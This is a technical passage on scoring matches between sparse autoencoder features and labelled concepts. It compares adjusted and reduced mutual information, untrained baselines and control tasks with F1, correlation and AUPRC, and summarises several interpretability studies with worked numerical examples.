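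Another method joins the documents into one long sequence and shifts all the labels by the same random distance, wrapping those past the end around to the start. The documents can differ in length, and nearly every run is preserved. However, the shift misaligns boundaries that the feature and the label share. In the block example, it usually makes each block of labels overlap two blocks of firings. For common features, the average MI over all shifts is 33 times the token-level value instead of 50 times, so the correction is still a third too small.

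Shifting also assumes that the kind of text stays the same throughout the dataset. If all the code comes first and all the news comes after it, a short shift leaves most of the code labels on code. Researchers should shuffle the documents before joining them.

The simplest approach is to record one value per document, such as whether the feature fires anywhere in it and whether the concept occurs. Ordinary AMI then applies, with documents as items. But longer documents are more likely to contain both. Suppose half the documents are short and half are long, and the feature and the concept each occur, independently, in 10% of the short ones and 50% of the long ones. They occur together in 13% of all documents, rather than the 9% expected from their overall rates of 30%, and the AMI is 0.03. Using passages of equal length avoids this problem, as does sampling one random token from each document,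 though sampling discards most of the data.

### Matches that need no training

Even a perfect shuffle test can't establish that a match comes from training, because language already has a lot of structure, and a network with random weights preserves some of it.

Suppose a text consists of 1,000 equally common words, 100 of which belong to a concept. An untrained feature might fire on ten words that are related only in that their vectors happen to point in similar directions. In a dictionary of 16,384 such features, there is an 88% chance that at least one fires on six or more words from the concept. At least 60% of that feature's firings are then on concept words, compared with a base rate of 10%. Each word recurs a thousand times in a million tokens, so this match would look highly significant in a test that shuffles tokens or documents. The association is real, but it comes from choosing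 among thousands of arbitrary sets of words.

An untrained baseline measures the size of this effect by repeating the same search with random weights and comparing the scores, as Klotz and colleagues did for their image features. The language model, the autoencoder or both can have random weights, and each choice tests something different.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. A separate language model wrote a description of each sampled feature and used it to predict where the feature would fire.

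In the largest model, these predictions were about as accurate for the random versions as for the trained one. Accuracy fell to near chance in a control that gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector, so that the token had no consistent representation. The gap between trained and random versions was wider for smaller models, which fits the clear difference Bricken and colleagues found in a one-layer model.

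The features differed more than the scores. In the random models, typical features fired on a single word, such as "trainers", "papers" or "tasks". Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of each feature's activation over tokens, which is low when a feature activates mostly on a few tokens. The entropy rose towards the later layers in the trained models but tended to stay low in the random ones. Labels that depend only on the word itself, such as its first letter, are therefore a weak test of what a language model has learned. Context-dependent labels should separate trained from random models much better.

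Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and put random weights in the autoencoder. For Gemma 2 2B, they used several versions with dictionaries of 73,728 features. One version froze the encoder, which determines where features fire, at random values, and another froze the decoder. A "soft-frozen" version let each decoder vector move only while its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more.

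In their headline comparison, these baselines scored 0.87 against 0.90 for full training on the accuracy of automatic descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing the model's factual answers. The closest matches generally came from the soft-frozen version, which is far from random. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 to a direction learned during training, whereas two random vectors in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The soft-frozen version also trains its encoder freely.

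The fully frozen versions did worse. With about 160 active features, one trained autoencoder explained 85% of the variance in the activations, compared with 79% for its soft-frozen version, 60% with a frozen encoder and 58% with a frozen decoder.

Sparse probing is the closest of these tests to concept matching. For each labelled concept, such as a profession or a programming language, it picks the feature whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, then trains a simple classifier on that feature. With about 225 active features, accuracy was 0.70 after full training, 0.70 with a frozen decoder and 0.65 with a frozen encoder, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The frozen encoder is the relevant baseline for AMI because AMI depends only on where features fire. This baseline achieved three-quarters of the fully trained autoencoder's advantage over guessing.

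A researcher can rescale a score by using an untrained baseline's score in place of the chance average in AMI's formula. For the accuracy of 0.70, this gives 0.40 when the baseline is guessing and 0.14 when it is the frozen encoder. The baseline has to use the same dictionary size, firing rates and selection procedure as the trained autoencoder, and its score should be averaged over several random initialisations. A noun feature that arose from random weights still detects nouns after this adjustment, but it is little evidence of the value of training.

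### Control tasks

Researchers who train probes, small classifiers that predict a label from a network's activations, faced a similar problem earlier, because a powerful probe can memorise which words have which label. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks, which give each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same every time the word recurs. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

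A control task keeps the network and replaces the labels, while an untrained baseline does the reverse. Researchers can apply the idea of a control task to feature matching by shuffling labels among words instead of tokens. In the example with 1,000 words, 88% of such shuffles would produce a best match of at least six concept words out of ten, so the untrained feature would no longer look remarkable.

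Shuffling labels among words is still too lenient when related words have similar vectors. A random direction may pick out several nouns together because their vectors are similar, but it would pick out several words that share a random label only by chance. Unlike a control task, an untrained baseline includes this effect. Control tasks also need a modified design for labels that vary with context, since a word like "saw" can be a noun or a verb.

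### The cost of sending the table

*Improved mutual information measure for classification and community detection* (Newman, Cantwell and Young, 2019) derives another definition of agreement from data compression, in which a sender transmits one grouping to a receiver who already knows the other. MI is roughly the amount of information per item that the receiver's knowledge saves. But the receiver can use that knowledge only after learning how the two groupings correspond, which requires the contingency table, and ordinary MI leaves out the information needed to send that table.

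If all tables with the given row and column totals are equally likely, and there are $\Omega$ of them, sending one costs $\ln \Omega$ nats. Subtracting this cost gives the reduced mutual information:

$$M = I - \frac{1}{N}\ln\Omega$$

The correction can change a ranking when there are many groups. A well-known network of friendships in a karate club has 34 members, who split into two factions. One algorithm finds two groups and another finds four, and each fits the factions except for one member. MI with the factions is 0.788 bits per member for two groups and 0.807 for four. There are 16 possible tables for two groups and 428 for four, so the correction is larger for four, and reduced MI is 0.670 bits for two groups and 0.550 for four. Newman and colleagues also clustered 178 wines made from three kinds of grape. Ordinary MI was higher for six clusters than for three (1.409 bits against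 1.380), but reduced MI was higher for three (1.266 against 1.202).

For one feature and a yes-or-no label, $\Omega$ is simply the number of possible overlaps. Newman and colleagues' exact formula also replaces $I$ with $-\frac{1}{N}\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability of the observed table under the permutation model. Reduced MI can then be written as

$$M = \frac{1}{N}\ln\frac{1/\Omega}{P}$$

It is positive when the observed table is less likely under shuffling than under a uniform choice among all possible tables. In the ten-item example, where the feature and the label each cover three items, there are four possible overlaps. The last column divides $M$ by its value for a perfect match:

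| Overlap | AMI | Normalised reduced MI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| 1 | −0.12 | −0.22 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

Unlike AMI, the exact version gives different scores to overlaps of 0 and 2 here, because shuffling produces an overlap of 0 more often than an overlap of 2. It doesn't detect direction in general, since a feature that fires on exactly the seven items without the label still scores 1.

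Newman and colleagues point out that AMI also subtracts roughly the information needed to send the table. The expected MI is approximately the average information per item needed to send a table when every shuffle is equally likely. The approximation is loose when there are few groups. In the ten-item case, sending the table takes 1.04 nats on average, while ten times the expected MI is 0.68 nats.

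They object that shuffling mostly produces tables with evenly spread counts, whereas researchers usually compare similar groupings, whose tables are uneven. AMI would therefore apply the wrong correction in realistic cases. However, Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2024), in *Mutual information and the encoding of contingency tables*, concede that the original reduced MI, which chooses uniformly among tables, "often overcorrects" because it encodes tables inefficiently. They propose an encoding with an adjustable parameter that lets uneven tables be sent in fewer bits.

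### What a user of AMI can answer

The best defence of AMI is that it measures something different. Its subtracted term is meant to describe unrelated groupings, so it is not a defect that shuffled tables look unrelated. AMI's zero is also easy to interpret because it is the average score over shuffles, which is not true of reduced MI. For a label on 10 of 10,000 items and features that fire on ten items each, normalised reduced MI averages about −0.03 for unrelated features and is +0.03 for a feature that shares a single item with the label.

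AMI and reduced MI often agree in practice. On the karate club network, AMI with the arithmetic mean is 0.83 for the division into two groups and 0.57 for the division into four, and reduced MI ranks the two divisions in the same order. Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, favour reduced MI but report "fairly similar outcomes" for the two in many tests on artificial networks. For a common feature and a common label on a million tokens, encoding the contingency table takes only about a hundred-thousandth of a nat per token, so neither correction matters.

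Their objection to symmetric normalisers is stronger. Dividing by an average of the two entropies penalises a detailed candidate grouping even when the detail is correct, because the candidate's own entropy raises the denominator. They recommend dividing by the score the reference would get against itself, which is the same for every candidate.

Dividing by the reference's entropy alone is only safe together with a correction for chance. In the network tests, one algorithm often found far too many communities, yet ordinary normalised MI frequently ranked it first. Dividing by the reference's entropy alone made this worse, because the symmetric normaliser partly offsets the bias towards many groups.

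A user of AMI can adopt the one-sided denominator, but it must be the same for every candidate. Jerdee and colleagues keep it constant by subtracting from the label's entropy the expected MI between the reference and a shuffled copy of itself. In the karate club, this gives 0.83 for two groups and 0.80 for four. If the usual formula is changed only by using the label's entropy as the upper bound, the denominator still subtracts an expected MI that depends on the candidate. That version gives 0.83 and 0.84, which reverses the order.

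Reduced MI doesn't solve the problem of runs either. Once the receiver has the table, the encoding gives equal probability to every arrangement of labels that fits it, including those that scatter a document's topic label across the whole dataset. A code that exploited the runs could send the labels in far fewer bits, with or without the feature, so the feature would save fewer bits than reduced MI suggests.

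## How the score compares with F1, correlation and other measures

Published work on matching single features to concepts mostly uses F1, intersection over union or correlation instead of AMI. For a binarised feature and a yes-or-no label, all of these measures use the same four counts as AMI and differ only in how they weigh them.

### Definitions

Suppose a feature fires on $a$ of $N$ items, the label applies to $b$, and $n$ items have both. Precision is the share of firings that are on the concept, $n/a$. Recall is the share of the concept's items on which the feature fires, $n/b$. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and intersection over union (IoU, also called the Jaccard index) divides the overlap by the number of items in either group:

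$$F_1 = \frac{2n}{a+b}, \qquad \mathrm{IoU} = \frac{n}{a+b-n}$$

F1 equals $2\,\mathrm{IoU}/(1+\mathrm{IoU})$, so the two always rank features in the same order.

The Pearson correlation between two yes-or-no variables is

$$r = \frac{Nn - ab}{\sqrt{a(N-a)\,b(N-b)}}$$

When the feature and the label are both rare, $r$ is close to the geometric mean of precision and recall. It is therefore higher than F1 for a feature with high precision and low recall, or the reverse.

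The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) also uses the strength of the activations. The researcher lowers a cut-off through the sorted activations and records precision $P_i$ and recall $R_i$ at each step $i$. The area is $\sum_i (R_i - R_{i-1})P_i$.

If features fire equally often, F1, IoU, correlation and AMI rank their better-than-chance matches to a given label in the same order, because all four scores rise as the overlap between feature and label increases above the chance value. The scores can rank such matches differently only when features fire at different rates or when a researcher compares scores across labels.

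### What unrelated features score

The table gives average scores for features unrelated to a label that applies to 1% of 10,000 items. The last column uses a yes-or-no version of each feature.

| Firing rate | F1 | IoU | Correlation | AMI | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 10% | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 50% | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0 | 0 | 0.010 |

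The average AUPRC is close to the label's frequency, regardless of how often the feature fires. F1 and IoU rise with the firing rate, but they remain negligible for a label this rare.

When a label is common, F1 can rank an unrelated feature above a related one. If 20% of words are nouns, an unrelated feature that fires on half of all words has an average F1 of 0.29, while a feature that fires on 1% of words, all of them nouns, has an F1 of 0.10. Correlation ranks the noun feature higher (0.20 versus 0), and so does AMI with the arithmetic mean (0.06 versus 0).

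*Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them* (Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues, 2022) proves that correlation has a constant baseline, meaning that random predictions get the same average score no matter how many items they put in each group. It also proves that F1 and IoU lack this property.

They also prove that no measure for yes-or-no classification can have a constant baseline, satisfy the triangle inequality and always give a higher score when a mistake is corrected. The proof uses a label that applies to a single item. A constant baseline requires random features that fire once and random features that fire twice to have the same average score. Combined with the triangle inequality, this means that a feature with two wrong firings must score at least as high as a feature with one, so correcting a mistake doesn't always raise the score. AMI has a constant baseline but neither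 of the other two properties. Correcting a mistake can lower its score because AMI doesn't distinguish positive from negative association.

The choice between F1 and correlation often makes little difference. When Gösgens and colleagues compared versions of a rain forecast, the two measures ranked them differently in 3.4% of comparisons.

A constant baseline doesn't guarantee that a measure gives the better clustering a higher score. *Systematic Analysis of Cluster Similarity Indices* (Gösgens, Tikhonov and Prokhorenkova, 2019) compared two algorithms that group news articles into events. The first scored higher on AMI (0.78 to 0.75), but the second scored higher on the adjusted Rand index (0.62 to 0.60), and users preferred the second in a live experiment. The comparison covered one product and scored whole clusterings, so it is only weak evidence about single features.

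### Removing and adding labels

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compared 18 measures of how well a concept describes a unit, meaning a neuron, a probe or an autoencoder feature. They argue that the correct concept should score higher than one that is too narrow or too broad, and they built a test for each error:

- The missing-labels test removes a random half of the concept's labels.
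- The extra-labels test adds labels to random items until there are twice as many.

A unit counted as a success if the score dropped by more than 0.001, with the measure's range scaled to 0 to 1. A measure passed if it succeeded on more than 90% of real units and more than 90% of simulated units in both tests. The real units came from image classifiers, linear probes and the output layers of two GPT-2 models. The simulated units matched their concept perfectly and fired on between 0.01% and 49.9% of items.

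Five measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, F1 and IoU. Individual results varied around the averages, and F1 and IoU detected the missing labels for only 57% of the output units of one scene classifier.

Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a prediction of the unit's firing, so their "recall" and "precision" are swapped compared with treating the feature as the detector. Their "recall" is the share of a unit's firings that carry the label. It failed the extra-labels test on every unit because adding labels can never reduce that share. Their "precision" is the share of labelled items on which the unit fires. It failed the missing-labels test because removing labels at random leaves that share unchanged on average.

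The area under the ROC curve (AUC) failed because it barely falls when wrong labels are added to a rare concept. The AUC is the probability that a random item on which the unit fires ranks above a random item on which it is silent, with ties counting half. If a concept covers 0.1% of items, adding an equal number of wrong labels affects only about 0.1% of the silent items, so the AUC falls by less than 0.001 even though half the labels are now wrong.

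Neither MI nor AMI was among the 18 measures. The closest was weighted pointwise mutual information, which adds up, over the items on which the unit fires, how much more strongly the concept is present than on average. Items on which the unit doesn't fire affect the score only through that average, which has an adjustable weight. The results were inconclusive, with success on 96% of real units when labels were missing but only 59% when there were extra labels.

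### Units with known meaning

A measure can pass both tests and still lead to poor descriptions, so Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the measures on units whose meaning they knew, such as the output neuron for a particular image class. In ten setups, they scored every pairing of a unit with a concept and used AUPRC to summarise how well the scores ranked correct pairings above incorrect ones. An AUPRC of 1 means that every correct pairing outscored every incorrect one.

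| Measure | Success, labels removed | Success, labels added | Known units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | 0.84 |
| F1 and IoU | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| Precision (their sense) | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Weighted pointwise MI | 96% | 59% | 0.80 |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | 0.77 |
| Recall (their sense) | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |

Correlation did best, and the measures that passed the label tests generally did better than those that failed. But adding 1 to every activation in one model, which shouldn't affect what a unit means, reduced cosine similarity's result from 0.90 to 0.04.

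The AUPRC in the table ranks items by the label and treats the unit's firing as the truth. Someone who uses a feature as a detector needs the version defined earlier, which ranks items by the unit's firing and treats the label as the truth. This detector version succeeded on more than 95% of real units in both label tests. With simulated units, it failed only when the extra labels covered nearly every item, because precision is then close to 1 however the items are ranked. On the known units it reached only 0.69, compared with 0.84 for the version in the table.

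These results come mainly from output neurons and supervised probes, which had a definite target during training. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that hidden units may behave differently, and they did not run these tests on sparse autoencoder features.

### The same tests for AMI

AMI's results on the missing-labels and extra-labels tests are easy to calculate. For example, if a feature fires on exactly the 100 items that have the label, out of 10,000, every measure starts at 1.

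| Measure | 50 labels removed | 100 labels added |
|---|---|---|
| AMI, minimum | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| AMI, geometric mean | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| AMI, arithmetic mean | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| AMI, maximum | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.70 |

AMI drops clearly in both tests with every normaliser. The calculation can be repeated for the firing rates that Oikarinen and colleagues simulated, here with the arithmetic mean and a large sample:

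| Firing rate | AMI, labels halved | AMI, labels doubled | F1 in both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49.9% | 0.34 | 0.004 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| 1% | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 0.1% | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| 0.01% | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

AMI would therefore pass the simulated tests. In the first row, doubling the labels makes the concept apply to 99.8% of items, so the labels give almost no information about where the feature fires. AMI falls almost to zero, but F1 stays at 0.67, the score an unrelated feature with the same firing rate would get.

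Oikarinen and colleagues also suggest a stricter rule, under which the drop must stay above some fixed amount however rare the concept is. AMI normalised by the minimum fails this rule because its score in both tests approaches 1 as the firing rate approaches zero. This failure has no practical importance, since the score is still only about 0.87 at a rate of 0.01%.

Scoring a perfect feature against randomly altered labels is an easy test, so passing it is necessary but not sufficient for a good measure. AMI falls further than F1 in most rows, which makes it a stricter scale but not necessarily a better way to choose features. Finding out whether it is better would require a test on units with known meaning, which the 2025 study did not run for AMI.

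The choice of measure can matter for imperfect features. AMI's ranking depended on the normaliser in the earlier comparison between a pure feature that finds a fifth of a concept and a noisier one that finds 45% of it. The noisier feature has a clearly higher F1 (0.45 against 0.33), but its correlation is almost the same as the pure feature's (0.449 against 0.447).

The choice of items can undermine any of these measures. To reduce labelling costs, some researchers score a unit on both its strongest activations and random items. Correlation failed the extra-labels test on such samples, succeeding on only 60% of real units. AMI would have the same problem. If the feature with 100 firings is scored on 25 of those firings and 25 random items, there is a 78% chance that none of the random items carries an extra label. AMI is then 1 for the doubled labels as well.

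### Matching several features to one label

Klotz and colleagues used F1 in the most thorough study of concept matching for sparse autoencoders. They trained four autoencoder designs on the internal activations of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. The images were bird photographs labelled for 312 attributes and everyday scenes labelled for 80 kinds of object.

Because of feature splitting, they allowed several features to match one label together. Their procedure is greedy and works only with yes-or-no values:

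1. Choose the feature that best matches the labelled items.
2. Remove the items on which it fires from the list of labelled items still to be covered.
3. Choose the feature that best matches the remaining items, and count the combination as firing whenever any of its features does.
4. Stop when a new feature no longer improves the combination's F1 with the full label, or when the combination reaches its maximum size, normally three.

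For choosing features, they recommend a version of F1 that favours precision, called $F_{0.5}$:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)PR}{\beta^2 P + R}, \qquad \beta = 0.5$$

Precision matters more than recall at this stage because later features can cover the items the first one misses but can't undo its false firings.

In the earlier example of eight words, the label "starts with S" covers "seal", "snake", "spoon" and "stone". Feature 3 fires on the last three, so its $F_{0.5}$ is 0.94 and the procedure picks it first. Feature 2, which fires on "seal" and "snake", is the best match for the remaining word, "seal", and adding it raises F1 from 0.86 to 1.

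Combinations of features scored higher than single features for every autoencoder design. The greedy procedure must remove items that are already covered, because combining the features with the highest individual scores adds redundant ones. For one 256-feature autoencoder trained on scenes, combinations of ten features scored 0.08 with the simple method and 0.34 with the greedy procedure. On the bird data, where combinations could include up to 20 features, half of the attributes needed no more than five.

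### Trained, untrained and random features

A larger dictionary offers more candidates, and searching over combinations adds even more, so selection bias raises the scores. Klotz and colleagues measured this with an untrained autoencoder, whose match score rose steadily as the dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 features, for both image models and both datasets. They therefore subtract the untrained autoencoder's score, obtained with the same matching procedure, from the trained autoencoder's score.

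Subtracting an untrained network's score resembles the numerator of AMI, which subtracts the score expected from shuffled items. But the difference is not divided by its largest possible value, so a perfect match scores 1 minus the baseline, and this maximum falls as the dictionary grows. The baseline may also suit some designs better than others. The plotted untrained scores come from a design with a fixed number of active features, whereas one of the trained designs learns its own thresholds. F1 depends on firing rates even for unrelated features, so a baseline with different rates may subtract too much or too little.

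They also checked whether various measures could tell trained autoencoders from untrained ones and from random activations. Their own match score, before subtraction, fell clearly in both control conditions. Three existing measures did worse:

- The monosemanticity score changed little between the three conditions on either dataset.
- A score based on predicting labels from features showed little difference on birds but did separate the conditions on scenes.
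- A measure of how well the autoencoder preserves similarities between images was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones.

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) introduces the monosemanticity score, which needs no concept labels. The score is the average similarity between pairs of images, as measured by a separate image model, with more weight given to pairs in which both images activate the feature strongly.

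Pach and colleagues showed 71 people the top images for two features and asked which set was more focused on a single concept. The answers agreed with the score 79% of the time, and 93.5% when the two features' scores were furthest apart. The two studies can both be right, because an untrained feature can fire on images that look alike, which people would judge as focused, without matching any labelled concept. Klotz and colleagues also averaged the score over all features to rate a whole autoencoder, whereas the participants compared individual features.

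### Dictionary size

Larger dictionaries didn't always match concepts better after the untrained score was subtracted. With CLIP and the bird photographs, two designs peaked at 256 and 512 features, a third peaked at 2,048, and the fourth was still improving at 4,096. On the scenes, scores generally rose with dictionary size or levelled off. Every design scored well below a classifier trained directly on the labels, so the activations contain concept information that the matched features don't capture.

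The early peaks may reflect the bird data more than a general weakness of large dictionaries. For the same two designs, reconstruction error on unseen bird images increased with dictionary size, which Klotz and colleagues interpret as overfitting to a small dataset. Dictionaries for language models are far larger but are also trained on far more data, so the best sizes in this study don't carry over to them.

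### Editing one thing in an image

A feature can match a label because it tracks something that usually appears alongside the concept. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. In each bird pair, one attribute changes, such as a solid breast becoming spotted. In each scene pair, one kind of object disappears. After checking, they kept 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 scene pairs. They reviewed every scene pair by hand. In a blind recheck, they rejected about 11% of the bird pairs that had passed the automatic check, so the bird data contain some faulty edits.

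For each pair, the features matched to the concept count as +1 if they switched on, −1 if they switched off and 0 if they stayed the same. The response score is the average for the added attribute minus the average for the removed one. For example, suppose the features for the added attribute switch on in 30% of pairs and off in 5%, while those for the removed attribute switch off in 20% and on in 10%. The score is $0.25 - (-0.10) = 0.35$. The maximum is 2 for birds and 1 for scenes, where nothing is added. Untrained and random features scored close to zero.

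Better matching did not always go with a better response:

| Images (CLIP) | Design | Match score | Response score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | BatchTopK, Matryoshka | peaks at 512 and 256 features | follows the match score closely |
| Birds | TopK | rises up to 2,048 | peaks early, then drops sharply |
| Scenes | BatchTopK, TopK | rises, then levels off | declines in the largest dictionaries |
| Scenes | Matryoshka | rises, then levels off | improves up to 2,048, but is lower overall |

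Match and response scores were positively correlated across all the bird autoencoders. For scenes, the correlation was near zero with combinations of features and negative with single features. A plausible reason is that large dictionaries contain more features for specific contexts, which match a label well because of what tends to surround the object. The decline was milder with DINOv2, so it depends partly on the image model.

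The researchers also checked how often features for unedited attributes switched on or off, which happened in 12% of cases for scenes and 21% for birds. They consider these rates low, but unrelated changes in one in five cases are substantial, especially when judging a single pair.

### Association, identification and response

A feature can be associated with a concept without identifying it, and it can identify a concept in a dataset without responding to it.

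AMI is well suited to measuring association because a feature unrelated to the label scores zero on average, however often the feature fires. Checking whether a score above zero could be luck still requires a shuffle test. In the earlier example, a feature and a label shared 1,300 tokens where chance would give 1,000. The association was beyond doubt, although AMI was close to zero. F1 was also low, at 0.013, compared with 0.010 by chance.

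AMI is less informative than precision and recall about how well a feature identifies a concept. If a concept covers 1% of items, a feature that fires on half of those items and no others has an AMI of 0.56. A feature that fires on all of them, but also on an equal number of items without the concept, has an AMI of 0.55. The first would be useful as evidence that the concept is present, and the second for collecting every possible example. Precision and recall distinguish the two features, so they belong next to any AMI score, as they do next to F1.

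Neither AMI nor any other score calculated from the same table can show whether a feature responds when only the concept changes. Klotz and colleagues found a feature matched to "sports ball" whose four strongest images all related to tennis, although one showed no ball. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 images contain a ball, 120 show tennis, and 90 show both. A feature that fires on all the tennis images and no others, and would still do so if the balls were erased, has an AMI of 0.68 and an F1 of 0.82 with the ball label.

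A researcher can expose the problem without edited images, but only if the dataset also has a label for tennis. The researcher calculates AMI within the 120 tennis images. The feature fires on all of them, so its AMI there is 0.

Editing the input also does not show whether the model uses the feature. To test that, researchers change the feature and observe the output. *AlignSAE* did this with questions about people's biographies, turning off the feature for one type of fact and turning on the feature for another. In the best case, the model switched to the other fact 94.8% of the time, but the features had been trained to represent those facts.

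### Faulty labels

Even a perfect feature can't score 1 against imperfect labels. If annotators miss 10 of 100 positive items and wrongly label 10 negative items as positive, a feature that detects the concept perfectly has an F1 of 0.90 and an AMI of 0.80.

Wrongly added labels especially affect the scores of rare concepts. If a concept is present in 1% of items and annotators wrongly apply its label to 1% of the rest, the number of labels roughly doubles, as in the extra-labels test, and the perfect feature's AMI falls to 0.55. Randomly missing labels are easier to handle because they leave recall unchanged on average. A researcher who knows that the labels are incomplete can therefore rely more on recall than on AMI or precision.

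The bird data contain several such problems. Some of the strongest images for the features matched to "striped breast" showed stripes but lacked the label. The features matched to "orange upperparts" also fired on birds with orange underparts, so a broader label such as "orange bird" might have given a much higher score. For "purple underparts", a rare attribute, none of the top four images was correct, so here the low score reflected a poor match.

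### Lost activation strength

Oikarinen and colleagues found that measures using the full activations did somewhat better than those that binarise them, and they suggest that no single cut-off suits every unit. Klotz and colleagues found the opposite for sparse features. Their procedure, which binarises activations, beat one that uses activation strength, both on the bird photographs and in nearly all of the edited-image tests. This may be partly because sparse autoencoders set most activations to zero, which gives a natural cut-off that output neurons lack. But the response score also uses binarised features, so it may favour a procedure that selects them in that form.

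The cut-off can change AMI a lot. Suppose a concept covers 100 of 10,000 items. A feature fires strongly on 100 items, 80 of which belong to the concept, and weakly on another 100, which include the concept's other 20 items. With a cut-off at zero, AMI is 0.55 and F1 is 0.67. Counting only the strong firings raises AMI to 0.65 and F1 to 0.80.

Unlike F1, AMI doesn't require a yes-or-no feature. A researcher can divide the items into three groups by activation strength (silent, weak and strong) and compare this partition with the label. The MI rises from 0.042 to 0.046 nats because the strength carries information about the label. But AMI stays at 0.55 when normalized by the arithmetic mean of the two entropies, because the extra group also increases the feature's entropy. Normalizing by the label's entropy alone would raise AMI from 0.75 to 0.82.
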